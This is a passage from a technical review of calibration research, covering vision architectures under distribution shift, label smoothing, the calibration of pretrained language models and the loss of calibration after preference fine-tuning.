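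The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments used only ResNets, so they could not show whether other designs would hold up better on distorted photographs.

### Comparing families of networks

Minderer and colleagues compared 180 models from 16 families, groups of networks that share a design and training method but usually differ in size. Most were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small pattern detectors across the whole image. One such family, BiT, consists of ResNets pretrained on large labelled collections. Two families, Vision Transformers (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, used no convolutions. ViT models cut an image into patches and process them with the transformer design from language models, while MLP-Mixer processes patches with simpler fully connected layers.

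They fitted each temperature on 10,000 clean ImageNet photographs and tested the networks on the other 40,000, as well as on four kinds of shifted data:

- ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected by nearly the same procedure as the original
- ImageNet-C, 75 artificially damaged versions of the test set, with effects such as blur and pixelation
- ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions
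- ImageNet-A, photographs that people can recognise but that a 50-layer ResNet gets wrong

Minderer and colleagues report results before and after temperature scaling, because a network's average over- or underconfidence can hide how its calibration responds to shift. Suppose heavy blur makes two networks 10 points more confident relative to their accuracy. Network A is calibrated on clean photographs, so its calibration error grows from 0 to 10 points. Network B is underconfident by 10 points on clean photographs, so its error shrinks from 10 to 0. Network B seems to benefit from blur, although blur affected both networks in the same way. If temperature scaling first corrected B's average confidence on clean photographs, B's error would also grow under blur.

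The EfficientNet-NoisyStudent family behaved like network B. Its calibration improved on damaged photographs before temperature scaling, but after scaling it worsened on them, as it did in every other family.

On clean photographs, the results for ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT overlapped before temperature scaling, but afterwards ViT networks had lower ECE than BiT networks of the same accuracy. The scaled BiT results agreed with those Guo and colleagues had reported for ResNets. The best ViT and MLP-Mixer networks were highly accurate and well calibrated with or without scaling, and their calibration deteriorated more slowly on damaged photographs.

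Minderer and colleagues compared different networks and found that those with the best combinations of accuracy and calibration on ImageNet generally kept that position on the shifted sets. Ovadia and colleagues found that gains on familiar data do not carry over, but they compared ways of estimating uncertainty with the same basic network, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

### Size and pretraining data

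Within most families, larger networks were slightly worse calibrated on clean photographs. One ViT misclassified 19.4% of them and had an ECE of 0.010, while a larger one misclassified 11.8% and had an ECE of 0.017. Under distribution shift, larger networks were better calibrated in most families, especially after temperature scaling. In ResNeXt-WSL, a family trained on social-media images and their hashtags, larger networks were better calibrated even on clean photographs. Minderer and colleagues did not investigate why.

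The differences on clean photographs are close to the limits of the measurement. With 100 bins of 400 photographs each, chance alone produces a typical gap of about 1.2 percentage points in a bin where accuracy is 90%. These chance gaps inflate the measured calibration error, but less so for more accurate networks. They should therefore make the larger networks look better calibrated, and cannot explain why those networks scored slightly worse. But among BiT networks, the number of bins determined whether the more accurate ones appeared better or worse calibrated.

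Minderer and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining data by comparing BiT networks pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the smallest network (BiT-R50x1) had ECEs of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. The ECEs of a larger one (BiT-R101x3) varied more but showed no steady trend, at 0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236. These networks also differed in how long they had trained, so the team ran further experiments that changed one factor at a time. The number of images again made no consistent difference to calibration. Longer pretraining made networks more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. In one comparison, it cut the larger network's error rate from 23.2% to 17.6% and raised its ECE from 0.019 to 0.028.

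These results contradict the idea that networks must become less calibrated as they become more accurate. Within a model family, larger networks are still somewhat less calibrated on familiar data, a weaker form of the size effect reported in 2017. But changing a BiT network's size does not give it a ViT's combination of accuracy and calibration.

Such small calibration differences may not matter much in practice. Minderer and colleagues considered a user who can reject low-confidence predictions for a fixed penalty. The most accurate BiT network had an error rate 8 percentage points lower than the smallest one, but an ECE 0.9 points higher. It still incurred a lower total penalty at any rejection rate up to 70%. They also compared a ViT with a ResNeXt that was more accurate but had a higher ECE by about the same amount. The ResNeXt still incurred the lower penalty in most practical settings.

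### The conjecture about architecture

Neither size nor pretraining explained the differences between families, so Minderer and colleagues suggested that architecture was a major cause. The two best-calibrated families had no convolutions, and the researchers speculated that the spatial assumptions built into convolutional networks might affect calibration. But they did not train the families in the same way, so the comparison does not isolate architecture.

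*An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) reported a counterexample in ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that borrows many design and training choices from transformers. The paper compared ConvNeXt with two transformers, ViT and Swin. All three were pretrained on the full ImageNet collection and then trained on its standard 1,000 classes. The table gives ECE in percent for the largest network tested from each family.

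| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 84.4% | 1.81 | 5.34 | 3.07 | 11.99 | 10.67 |
| Swin-L | 85.8% | 5.50 | 3.03 | 2.14 | 6.19 | 8.72 |
| ConvNeXt-XL (convolutional) | 86.6% | 2.38 | 4.00 | 2.92 | 7.54 | 11.16 |

ConvNeXt was better calibrated than ViT on three of the four shifted sets, but the two transformers, ViT and Swin-L, differed from each other as much as either did from ConvNeXt. Pinto and colleagues found "no clear winner". Swin-L had the highest ECE on ImageNet and the lowest on all the shifted sets, which could mean that, like network B, it is underconfident on ImageNet.

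Seemingly minor choices can also change the comparison. When Pinto and colleagues prepared the input images differently, the accuracy of BiT-R50x1 rose from 74.0% to 80.1% and its ECE fell from 3.49% to 1.58%. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) finds a ViT better calibrated than a ResNet at every brightness level tested, using a measure that doesn't require bins. But it compares only one pair of networks, which is not enough to show that the ViT is better calibrated because it lacks convolutions.

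### Label smoothing

Training methods offer another explanation, and label smoothing is one of the most common. Ordinary training labels give the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Label smoothing moves a small share $\alpha$ of that probability evenly across all $K$ classes:

$$y_k^{\text{smooth}} = (1 - \alpha)\, y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes, smoothing sets the target to 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each of the others. The loss on a training example is lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by $\ln 9001$, or about 9.1, so widening the gap further increases the loss.

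In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) found that label smoothing calibrated networks almost as well as temperature scaling on data like the training set. On CIFAR-100, a 56-layer ResNet had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.150 with ordinary labels, 0.024 with label smoothing and 0.021 with temperature scaling. For a different network on ImageNet, the figures were 0.071, 0.035 and 0.022.

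Minderer and colleagues argue that label smoothing only shifts a network's average confidence and does not improve its underlying calibration. They trained EfficientNet networks with different amounts of smoothing and tested them on corrupted images. Before temperature scaling, the best amount of smoothing depended on how severe the corruption was. After temperature scaling, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity. In their main comparison, only EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, the strongly underconfident family, was trained with label smoothing.

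Smoothing also makes confidence less useful for finding mistakes. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained a ResNet and a ViT on ImageNet, changing only the amount of smoothing. When they required an error rate of at most 1% among accepted predictions, the smoothed networks had to reject almost all their predictions.

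Their explanation starts from the gradient of the loss. If a prediction has true probability $q$ of being right, label smoothing adds a downward push of $\alpha(q - 1/K)$ on its logit. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes, the push is about 0.095 for a prediction that is 95% likely to be right and 0.030 for one that is 30% likely. Label smoothing therefore lowers confidence more for predictions that are likely to be right, which makes them harder to tell by confidence from those likely to be wrong. As a result, it can improve ECE while making AUROC worse.

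The lost information also matters in distillation, where a second network (the student) learns from the probabilities of the first (the teacher). In a digit-recognition experiment by Müller and colleagues, a teacher trained without label smoothing had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student had an error rate of 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing was more accurate, at 0.59%, but its student's error rate was 0.91%. According to their analysis, smoothing had removed information about how much each example resembled the wrong classes.

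### Recent networks that are underconfident

Some later ImageNet networks are underconfident, unlike the overconfident networks of 2017. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with a ResNet, a ViT and a Swin. The newer networks were more accurate but underconfident on clean photographs, so their ECE was higher. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for the ViT.

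On ImageNet-V2, the newer networks' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older networks' rose by 0.016 to 0.051. The newer networks' ECE also fell as artificial damage to photographs got worse, as expected of underconfident networks. Temperature scaling made them more confident, which improved calibration on clean photographs but could worsen it under shift. At the two highest levels of damage, it raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034.

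Hekler and colleagues say their results contradict the 2021 findings. They are right about uncorrected ECE, which was worse for the more accurate networks. But temperature scaling reduced ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the ViT, so ConvNeXt, the more accurate network, was at least as well calibrated once its average confidence was corrected. The 2021 pattern therefore seems to hold for ConvNeXt after temperature scaling, though six networks are too few to establish a general trend.

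Hekler and colleagues did not test what caused the underconfidence, but architecture alone is an unlikely explanation. Pinto and colleagues tested the same size of ConvNeXt, also pretrained on the full ImageNet collection, and measured an ECE of only 0.029 at 85.5% accuracy. Differences in training or image preparation are more likely causes. Label smoothing can make networks underconfident, and Xia and colleagues note that it is so common on ImageNet that papers often don't mention it. *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (2025) reports that mixup, which trains networks on blends of two images and their labels, also tended to make them underconfident when applied strongly.

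Underconfidence can also come from the way researchers turn scores into probabilities. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes CLIP and SigLIP, which match images with text, as underconfident because their raw similarity scores give nearly uniform probabilities. These scores are cosine similarities, which lie between −1 and 1, so a softmax over 1,000 classes without rescaling cannot give even a perfect match a probability above 1%. Minderer and colleagues had found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy, so this underconfidence is probably weak evidence of what the network learned.

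Some current vision models are overconfident. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) examined seven models that reconstruct scenes from images and found them overconfident wherever the data allowed a check. Longer training did not help. In one experiment, the confidence estimates were calibrated on the training images but overconfident on new ones, much like those of the 2017 classifiers.

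### Shifts outside ImageNet

Hospitals and satellite operators face changes such as a new scanner or a different region, rather than artificial blur. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models for eight tasks with realistic shifts, including mammography, chest X-rays and wildlife photographs. Classifiers that started from large pretrained models such as DINOv2 and CLIP were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data. A separate comparison of model sizes suggested that pretraining caused the difference.

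This is compatible with the BiT results, because all the BiT networks had some pretraining and differed only in how much. Pretraining may matter most when the final task has too little data to train a large network from scratch.

Roschewitz and colleagues also found that improving calibration on shifted data often worsened it on familiar data. Adding a small number of unrelated texture photographs to the calibration set made temperature scaling work better under shift, but on several tasks it raised ECE on familiar images. Combining label smoothing with a penalty on confident predictions had a similar drawback. These results fit the idea that such methods often prepare a network for a particular amount of shift by lowering its confidence on all inputs.

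Architecture rankings from ImageNet did not transfer to medical images. Hekler and colleagues adapted four of their networks to breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal scans, and the two convolutional networks were more accurate and better calibrated than the other two on all four. The ultrasound result is weak evidence because that dataset has only 780 images. On damaged images of skin lesions, ECE rose with the error rate even for ConvNeXt and BEiT, whose ECE had fallen on damaged ImageNet photographs. The same designs behaved differently after new training, which supports Hekler and colleagues' view that training, not architecture, produced the ImageNet pattern.

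*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that the effect of temperature scaling varied widely across satellite-image models. At the highest level of shift, temperature scaling raised ECE by 0.058 for DOFA-Base and lowered it by 0.057 for Prithvi. Ensembles reduced ECE for most models, by as much as 0.182, but raised it by 0.027 for Prithvi. A developer who expects such shifts needs labelled examples from the new conditions to know whether a correction will help.

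## Reports that large pretrained language models are well calibrated

Early tests of pretrained language models suggested that pretraining helps calibration, as it seemed to in some image classifiers. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) tested BERT and RoBERTa, two 110-million-parameter transformers pretrained to fill in missing words in large collections of text. They trained both further on labelled examples of three tasks: judging whether one sentence implies another, whether two questions mean the same thing, and which of four continuations of a sentence is most plausible. They then measured ECE on new examples from the same dataset and on a similar task from a dataset not used in training. For comparison, they trained two smaller networks, DA and ESIM, without this pretraining. The table gives ECE in percent.

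| Task | Test data | DA | ESIM | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implication | Familiar | 1.02 | 1.33 | 2.54 | 1.93 |
| Implication | Unfamiliar | 8.79 | 12.78 | 7.03 | 3.62 |
| Same meaning | Familiar | 3.37 | 3.65 | 2.71 | 2.33 |
| Same meaning | Unfamiliar | 9.79 | 8.38 | 8.51 | 9.55 |
| Continuation | Familiar | 5.98 | 7.01 | 2.49 | 1.76 |
| Continuation | Unfamiliar | 40.37 | 19.57 | 12.62 | 11.93 |

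Desai and Durrett's headline figure, a calibration error up to 3.5 times lower on unfamiliar data, comes from comparing RoBERTa with ESIM on the implication task. The pretrained models had no clear advantage on unfamiliar pairs of sentences from Twitter, and on familiar implication examples the smallest network was the best calibrated. The older networks also differ from BERT and RoBERTa in size and design, so comparing them is a poor test of pretraining itself. Comparing BERT with RoBERTa is a better test because their designs are similar and RoBERTa had more pretraining. RoBERTa had the lower ECE in five of the six rows.

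Even the pretrained models were poorly calibrated on the hardest unfamiliar data. Temperature scaling reduced RoBERTa's ECE to 0.76% on familiar continuations, but only from 11.93% to 11.22% on unfamiliar ones. The best temperature was 1.10 for the familiar data and 2.77 for the unfamiliar data. Image classifiers had shown the same weakness under distribution shift.

BERT and RoBERTa chose from a fixed list of labels. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) studied models that write their answers, mainly T5 and UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained on many question-answering datasets. To get a confidence, they multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in each candidate answer and rescaled the products to add up to 1 across the candidates. Their answer to whether these confidences were calibrated was "a relatively emphatic no". A UnifiedQA model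 with 3 billion parameters answered 77% of ordinary multiple-choice questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.095. On a harder set of exam questions, its accuracy was 44% and its ECE was 0.222. Most of its confidences were close to 0 or 1.

Further training on the candidate answers, followed by temperature scaling, reduced these errors to 0.049 and 0.075. The larger, 11-billion-parameter version had ECEs of 0.067 and 0.175 before any correction. It was both more accurate and better calibrated than the smaller version, a pattern not seen in the image classifiers of 2017. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this difference arises because language models are trained on far more data than CIFAR-100 contains. Their explanation is plausible, but two sizes of one model are too few to establish a trend.

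They also found that T5's confidence depended on the wording of an answer as well as its meaning, a problem that image classifiers do not have. In one question about a character who had practised for months for a driving exam, T5 gave the correct answer, "devoted", a probability of 0.04. When they changed the word to "dedicated", the probability rose to 0.94.

### Reading confidence from an option letter

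Much of the evidence that large language models are well calibrated comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, tested base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. They pretrained all four on 850 billion tokens, so the models differ mainly in size.

The researchers use a multiple-choice format, so the wording of an answer doesn't matter. The prompt contains the question, then the options labelled (A), (B), (C) and so on, and ends with "Answer:". The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the researchers look up the probabilities of the letters. Suppose the model gives 0.06 to A, 0.72 to B, 0.02 to C and the remaining 0.20 to tokens that are not options. Dividing each letter's probability by their total of 0.80 gives 0.075, 0.90 and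 0.025, so the model's answer is B, with a confidence of 0.90.

In this format, the largest models were well calibrated on BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of language tasks, and on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. ECE fell as model size increased in almost all cases. It also fell when the prompt began with five worked examples from the same test. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated even on logic puzzles that it often got wrong, and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Across BIG-Bench tasks, Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration.

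Their calibration charts look somewhat better than their ECE figures because the charts include the probabilities of all the options. Most options are wrong and get low probabilities, which are easy to calibrate. They computed ECE from only the top answer, which they note gives a larger error. The charts are therefore weaker evidence than the ECE trend about how far to trust the answer a model chooses.

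### Where the multiple-choice result fails

Calibration got much worse and accuracy fell when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in each MMLU question with "none of the above". Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option far too rarely, and 20 worked examples did not correct this. Using "none of the above" properly requires judging whether each listed answer is right on its own, whereas ordinary options only require comparing the answers with each other.

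The models did better when Kadavath and colleagues asked them directly whether a single proposed answer was "True" or "False". Half of the proposed answers were correct. The largest model was well calibrated except at very high and very low probabilities, where it was overconfident. The failure with "none of the above" may therefore come more from how models handle that phrase than from an inability to judge single answers.

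Good calibration also depends on showing the model the options before it answers. If the question is who the first US president was and the prompt lists no options, the model might give 0.4 to "Washington", 0.3 to "George Washington" and 0.2 to longer versions of the same answer. It would then be right 90% of the time, but its most likely wording would have a probability of only 0.4. Even with the options listed, Kadavath and colleagues found calibration poorer when the model had to write out its choice, as in BIG-Bench's default format, than when it answered with a letter. Jiang and colleagues had also listed the options but scored the full text of each answer, which may partly explain why their results were worse. The models in the two papers also differed in size and training, so the papers do not contradict each other.

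### P(True): judging an answer after writing it

Most uses of a language model do not come with a list of options, so Kadavath and colleagues sampled a free-text answer from the model, put it in a new prompt as a proposed answer, and asked the same model whether it was true or false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the letter that stands for "True". The method requires no further training.

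They tested P(True) on trivia, arithmetic, missing words in passages, mathematical word problems and short programs. Without worked examples from the task, P(True) tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but was poorly calibrated and often close to 50%. Adding twenty worked examples made it reasonably well calibrated. The examples improved calibration more than AUROC, so they mostly corrected the level of the probabilities and did less to separate right answers from wrong ones.

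Judging its own answers is harder for a model than judging answers written by people, because the wrong answers it samples are ones it gave substantial probability. In line with this, models of every size were better at classifying answers sampled from smaller models. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them helped on short-answer tasks, but less on programs and word problems.

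Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than answers in general, and the difference grew with model size. The smaller models' calibration is less informative. They got nearly every question wrong on the hardest tasks, so a P(True) near zero for every answer was well calibrated without identifying any correct ones.

### P(IK): predicting success from the question

P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", is an estimate of whether the model will answer a question correctly, made before it proposes an answer. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each training question and calculated the fraction that were right. They added a small output layer to the model and trained the whole network to predict that fraction from the question alone.

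On new trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) was very well calibrated. To test whether this calibration carried over to other tasks, the researchers trained one version only on trivia and another on trivia, arithmetic, missing words and Python programs. Neither version trained on the mathematical word problems.

| Test questions | AUROC, trivia only | Brier, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, four tasks |
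|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing words | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python programs | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The version trained only on trivia was even better at separating questions the model could answer from those it could not on arithmetic than on trivia. But its Brier score on arithmetic was 0.194, compared with 0.042 after training on arithmetic. Most of that difference must come from calibration, since the AUROC was already high. On missing-word questions, its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 from a constant forecast of 0.5, because P(IK) was too low on almost every question.

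P(IK) can rank questions well and still be far too low, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Training on trivia probably taught the network some general signs that a question is hard, and how often the model correctly answers trivia questions with those signs. The signs can still be useful in arithmetic, even when the success rates are quite different. P(IK) was too low on most new tasks, but training on more tasks changed it from too low to too high on word problems.

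P(IK) may also measure how hard a question is for models in general rather than what a particular model knows. Kadavath and colleagues checked this with two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. Model B's averages were 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. The scores therefore contain some information about the individual model, but differences of 6 or 7 percentage points are small for questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

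P(IK) rose when the prompt contained relevant information. For a question about which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, it increased from 18% to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho hall of fame before the question, although the training had included no such articles. All of these results are for base models. The preference-tuned models in the same paper looked much worse calibrated until the researchers adjusted their temperature.

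### Size and training time in the Pythia models

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) could study size and training time more closely because they used Pythia, a family of eight public base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight were trained on the same text in the same order, and their developers published copies saved throughout training. Zhu and colleagues measured ECE on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in Wikipedia text, and answering MMLU questions by letter.

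On ordinary text, every model had an ECE below 0.1, and size made little difference. On names, which depend more on factual knowledge, larger models were more accurate and better calibrated. On MMLU, every model scored only slightly above chance, but ECE fell steadily with size because the larger models' confidence was lower and so closer to their accuracy. For example, a small model might be 45% confident and 26% accurate on four-choice questions, while a larger one is 30% confident and 27% accurate. The larger model would be much better calibrated but only slightly better at answering the questions.

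Training time had a similar effect in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. On ordinary text, ECE fell very early and then stayed low while accuracy kept improving. On MMLU, ECE fell during most of training but rose at the final checkpoint. Zhu and colleagues suggest that overfitting may be the reason, but they had no later checkpoints to test this. They found the same trend with model size in LLaMA 2, OPT and FLAN-T5, but the original LLaMA models did not follow it consistently.

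More recent work supports the result for ordinary text. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, recalibrated the next-token probabilities of 45 public checkpoints. This reduced log loss on held-out text by less than 0.34%, so the checkpoints had little miscalibration of the kind the correction could detect. They also note that, like the constant forecaster, a model that ignored context and always predicted each token's overall frequency would be perfectly calibrated.

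### From one token to a page

Next-token tests measure how well a model predicts each token of human-written text. When the model writes a page, each prediction depends on tokens it generated itself. Generation can therefore create its own distribution shift, because one odd word produces a context unlike those in the training data, which makes the next prediction less certain and another odd word more likely.

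Entropy calibration measures this effect. Entropy is the average loss a model would expect if its own probabilities were correct. If a model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the entropy is 0.61. If the first token really appears 70% of the time, the average log loss is 0.61 too, but if it appears only 50% of the time, the loss is 0.78. A language model $\hat{p}$ is entropy calibrated if its entropy over the text it generates equals its log loss on human text from the true distribution $p^*$:

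$$H(\hat{p}) = \mathcal{L}(p^* \,\|\, \hat{p})$$

*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced this test and found large failures. It reported both quantities as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words that would leave the same uncertainty. GPT-2's perplexity was 23.7 on human text but 61.2 on its own long generations. Three other models, including two LSTMs, an older type, also became more uncertain as they generated text.

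Braverman and colleagues also explain why accurate next-token predictions give no firm guarantee. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average extra loss per token that comes from the difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Over $T$ tokens, the extra loss adds up to $T\varepsilon$. For any property $f$ of the text whose size is at most $B$, Pinsker's inequality then gives

$$\bigl| \mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[f] \bigr| \le B\sqrt{2T\varepsilon}$$

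With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the square root is 0.014 for one token and 0.45 for 1,000 tokens. This is a worst-case limit, but the measured increases in entropy show that the problem also arises in practice.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, asked whether larger models eliminate the gap between the entropy of generated text and log loss on human text. They tested four families of base models, from 410 million to 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems. Each model received the first 128 tokens of a human text and wrote up to 1,024 more. Entropy rose above log loss as the generations grew longer, while log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly.

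For articles and stories, the calibration error was roughly proportional to model size raised to the power −0.05, so a model ten times larger has an error only 11% smaller. For code, the exponent was about −0.3, so a tenfold increase in size halves the error. The newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, improved faster than the older ones on articles and stories, with an exponent of about −0.13. Even so, a tenfold increase in size reduces their error by only 26%.

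Cao and colleagues explain the slow progress by the large number of rare words and ideas in human writing. In their simplified model, a generation goes off course when it includes a token that appeared only once in training. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common token is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, the chance of producing such a token falls with the number of training tokens $m$ as

$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

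For ordinary text, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and more data hardly helps. For code, the researchers measured $\alpha = 1.5$, which gives an exponent of −0.33, close to the observed value. This explanation accounts for the difference between text and code, but they acknowledge that three datasets are too few to confirm it.

Models still produce long, coherent documents in everyday use. Developers usually sample at a lower temperature or exclude unlikely tokens, which keeps the entropy down. Cao and colleagues found that lowering the temperature increased log loss on human text, because the model then gave too little probability to less common continuations. They prove that one can in principle correct the entropy without increasing log loss, if another model can predict how uncertain the rest of the text will be after each possible next token. Their procedure is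 impractical because it would need a separate predictor for every token in the vocabulary at every step.

A model could pass this test and still write false statements with great confidence, because entropy calibration compares two averages and does not check facts. Multiplying the token probabilities does not give a useful confidence for a long passage either. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole passage has a probability of less than one in a billion, whether or not its claims are true, because the same claims can be written in so many ways. A calibrated confidence in the passage requires a further step that estimates the probability that its claims are right, such as P(True).

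### What larger models improve

GPT-4 was also better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on US medical licensing questions. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) measured confidence by the probabilities each model assigned to the answer options. Among answers with a confidence of about 0.96, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time and GPT-3.5 only 55%. Nori and colleagues suggest that calibration may improve with scale, but their comparison is weak evidence for this because the released GPT-4 was not a base model and the two models differed in more than size.

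ECE can fall without a model becoming better at expressing doubt. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tested confidence that models state in words and found a median between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model and task. Larger models had a lower ECE only because their accuracy had risen towards that level. If stated confidence stays at 0.9 while accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the gap shrinks from 40 points to 10, but the stated confidence is no more useful for spotting mistakes. For semantic confidence, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found no correlation between calibration and the capability of base models that answered without written reasoning.

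The effect of size therefore depends on which confidence researchers measure:

| Kind of confidence | Effect of a larger model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Next token of human text | Little change, since small models are already well calibrated | Zhu and colleagues |
| Letter of a listed option | Lower ECE in most families | Kadavath and colleagues; Zhu and colleagues |
| Full text of a listed answer | Lower ECE, but from only two sizes | Jiang and colleagues |
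| P(True) | Better on most tasks, with worked examples needed for good calibration | Kadavath and colleagues |
| P(IK) | Better separation and calibration, but still often poorly calibrated on new tasks | Kadavath and colleagues |
| Verbalized confidence | Lower ECE through higher accuracy, with almost no change in stated confidence | *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral* |
| Semantic confidence | No clear effect in base models | *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* |
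| Entropy of long generated text | Very slow improvement for prose, faster for code | Cao and colleagues |

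## Calibration loss after preference fine-tuning

Kadavath and colleagues worked mainly with base models, but they also ran a quick experiment on models they had further trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. These models looked badly miscalibrated on three tests. Dividing their logits by a temperature of 2.5 corrected most of the error on all three.

A single temperature works well when training has enlarged all the logits by roughly the same factor, as in the overconfident image classifiers. Its success on three tests suggests that RLHF had enlarged the logits in roughly this way. The paper points to a similar result on gender bias, where RLHF models scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature.

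Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways that no change in temperature could correct, for example by raising confidence much more in some subjects than in others. Their evidence is a set of calibration curves for one developer's models, which is too little to show how often changing the temperature repairs the damage.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

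OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows the same kind of loss in a much stronger model. In its calibration plots for a subset of MMLU, the base model's confidence generally matches its accuracy, with an ECE of 0.007. After post-training, which means all the training that follows pretraining, the ECE is 0.074. OpenAI writes that post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

GPT-4's accuracy did not fall along with its calibration. On the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tried, the base and RLHF models did equally well on average. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, accuracy improved greatly after RLHF.

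GPT-4's ECE of 0.074 may understate how overconfident it was in the answers it chose. The plots, like the calibration charts of Kadavath and colleagues, include the model's confidence in every option, not only the chosen one. Suppose a model gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.94 and the other three options 0.02 each, and its chosen answer is right 80% of the time. It is overconfident in that answer by 14 points. Each of the other options is correct about 6.7% of the time, a gap of 4.7 points, so the average gap over all four is 7 points. If OpenAI calculated ECE from all four options, GPT-4 could have been overconfident by about 14 points in its chosen answers.

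OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, architecture or training data, and it described the training method only in general terms. Post-training used both human preferences and rule-based reward models, which are classifiers used to reward GPT-4 for refusing harmful requests in the desired style. The two plots therefore cannot show which part of post-training reduced calibration. The loss may also vary between tests. When Nori and colleagues tested the released GPT-4 on medical licensing questions, its high-confidence answers were right almost as often as its confidence implied.

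### The same comparison on open models

Researchers can make this comparison themselves when a developer publishes both the base and fine-tuned models. He, Cui and colleagues (2023) did so in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*. They used Llama models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, pairing the first Llama models with Vicuna and the Llama 2 models with Llama-2-Chat. They turned seven tasks, including exam questions, logic puzzles, toxic comments and film reviews, into multiple-choice questions and took each model's confidence from the probability of the answer letter.

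Every fine-tuned model, whatever its size, had a higher ECE than its base model when averaged over all the tasks. Among the larger models, the accuracy gap between fine-tuned and base versions shrank or reversed, but the calibration gap remained. Lower accuracy therefore can't fully explain the fine-tuned models' overconfidence. Ren and colleagues also found a higher average RMS calibration error in chat models than in base models.

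Five worked examples in the prompt greatly improved the base models' calibration but made little difference to the fine-tuned ones. Much of the base models' improvement came from learning the expected format. He and colleagues split the probability of a letter into two factors:

$$P(\text{B}) = P(\text{B} \mid \text{reply starts with a letter}) \times P(\text{reply starts with a letter})$$

Without examples, a base model may assign much of its probability to other kinds of reply, such as an explanation. Suppose it gives the four letters a total probability of 0.30, of which B gets 0.24. Its measured confidence is 0.24, although B has 80% of the probability assigned to letters. If five examples raise the total to nearly 1, the measured confidence rises to about 0.80. An opening bracket before the letter gave a similar cue and narrowed the difference between prompts with and without examples.

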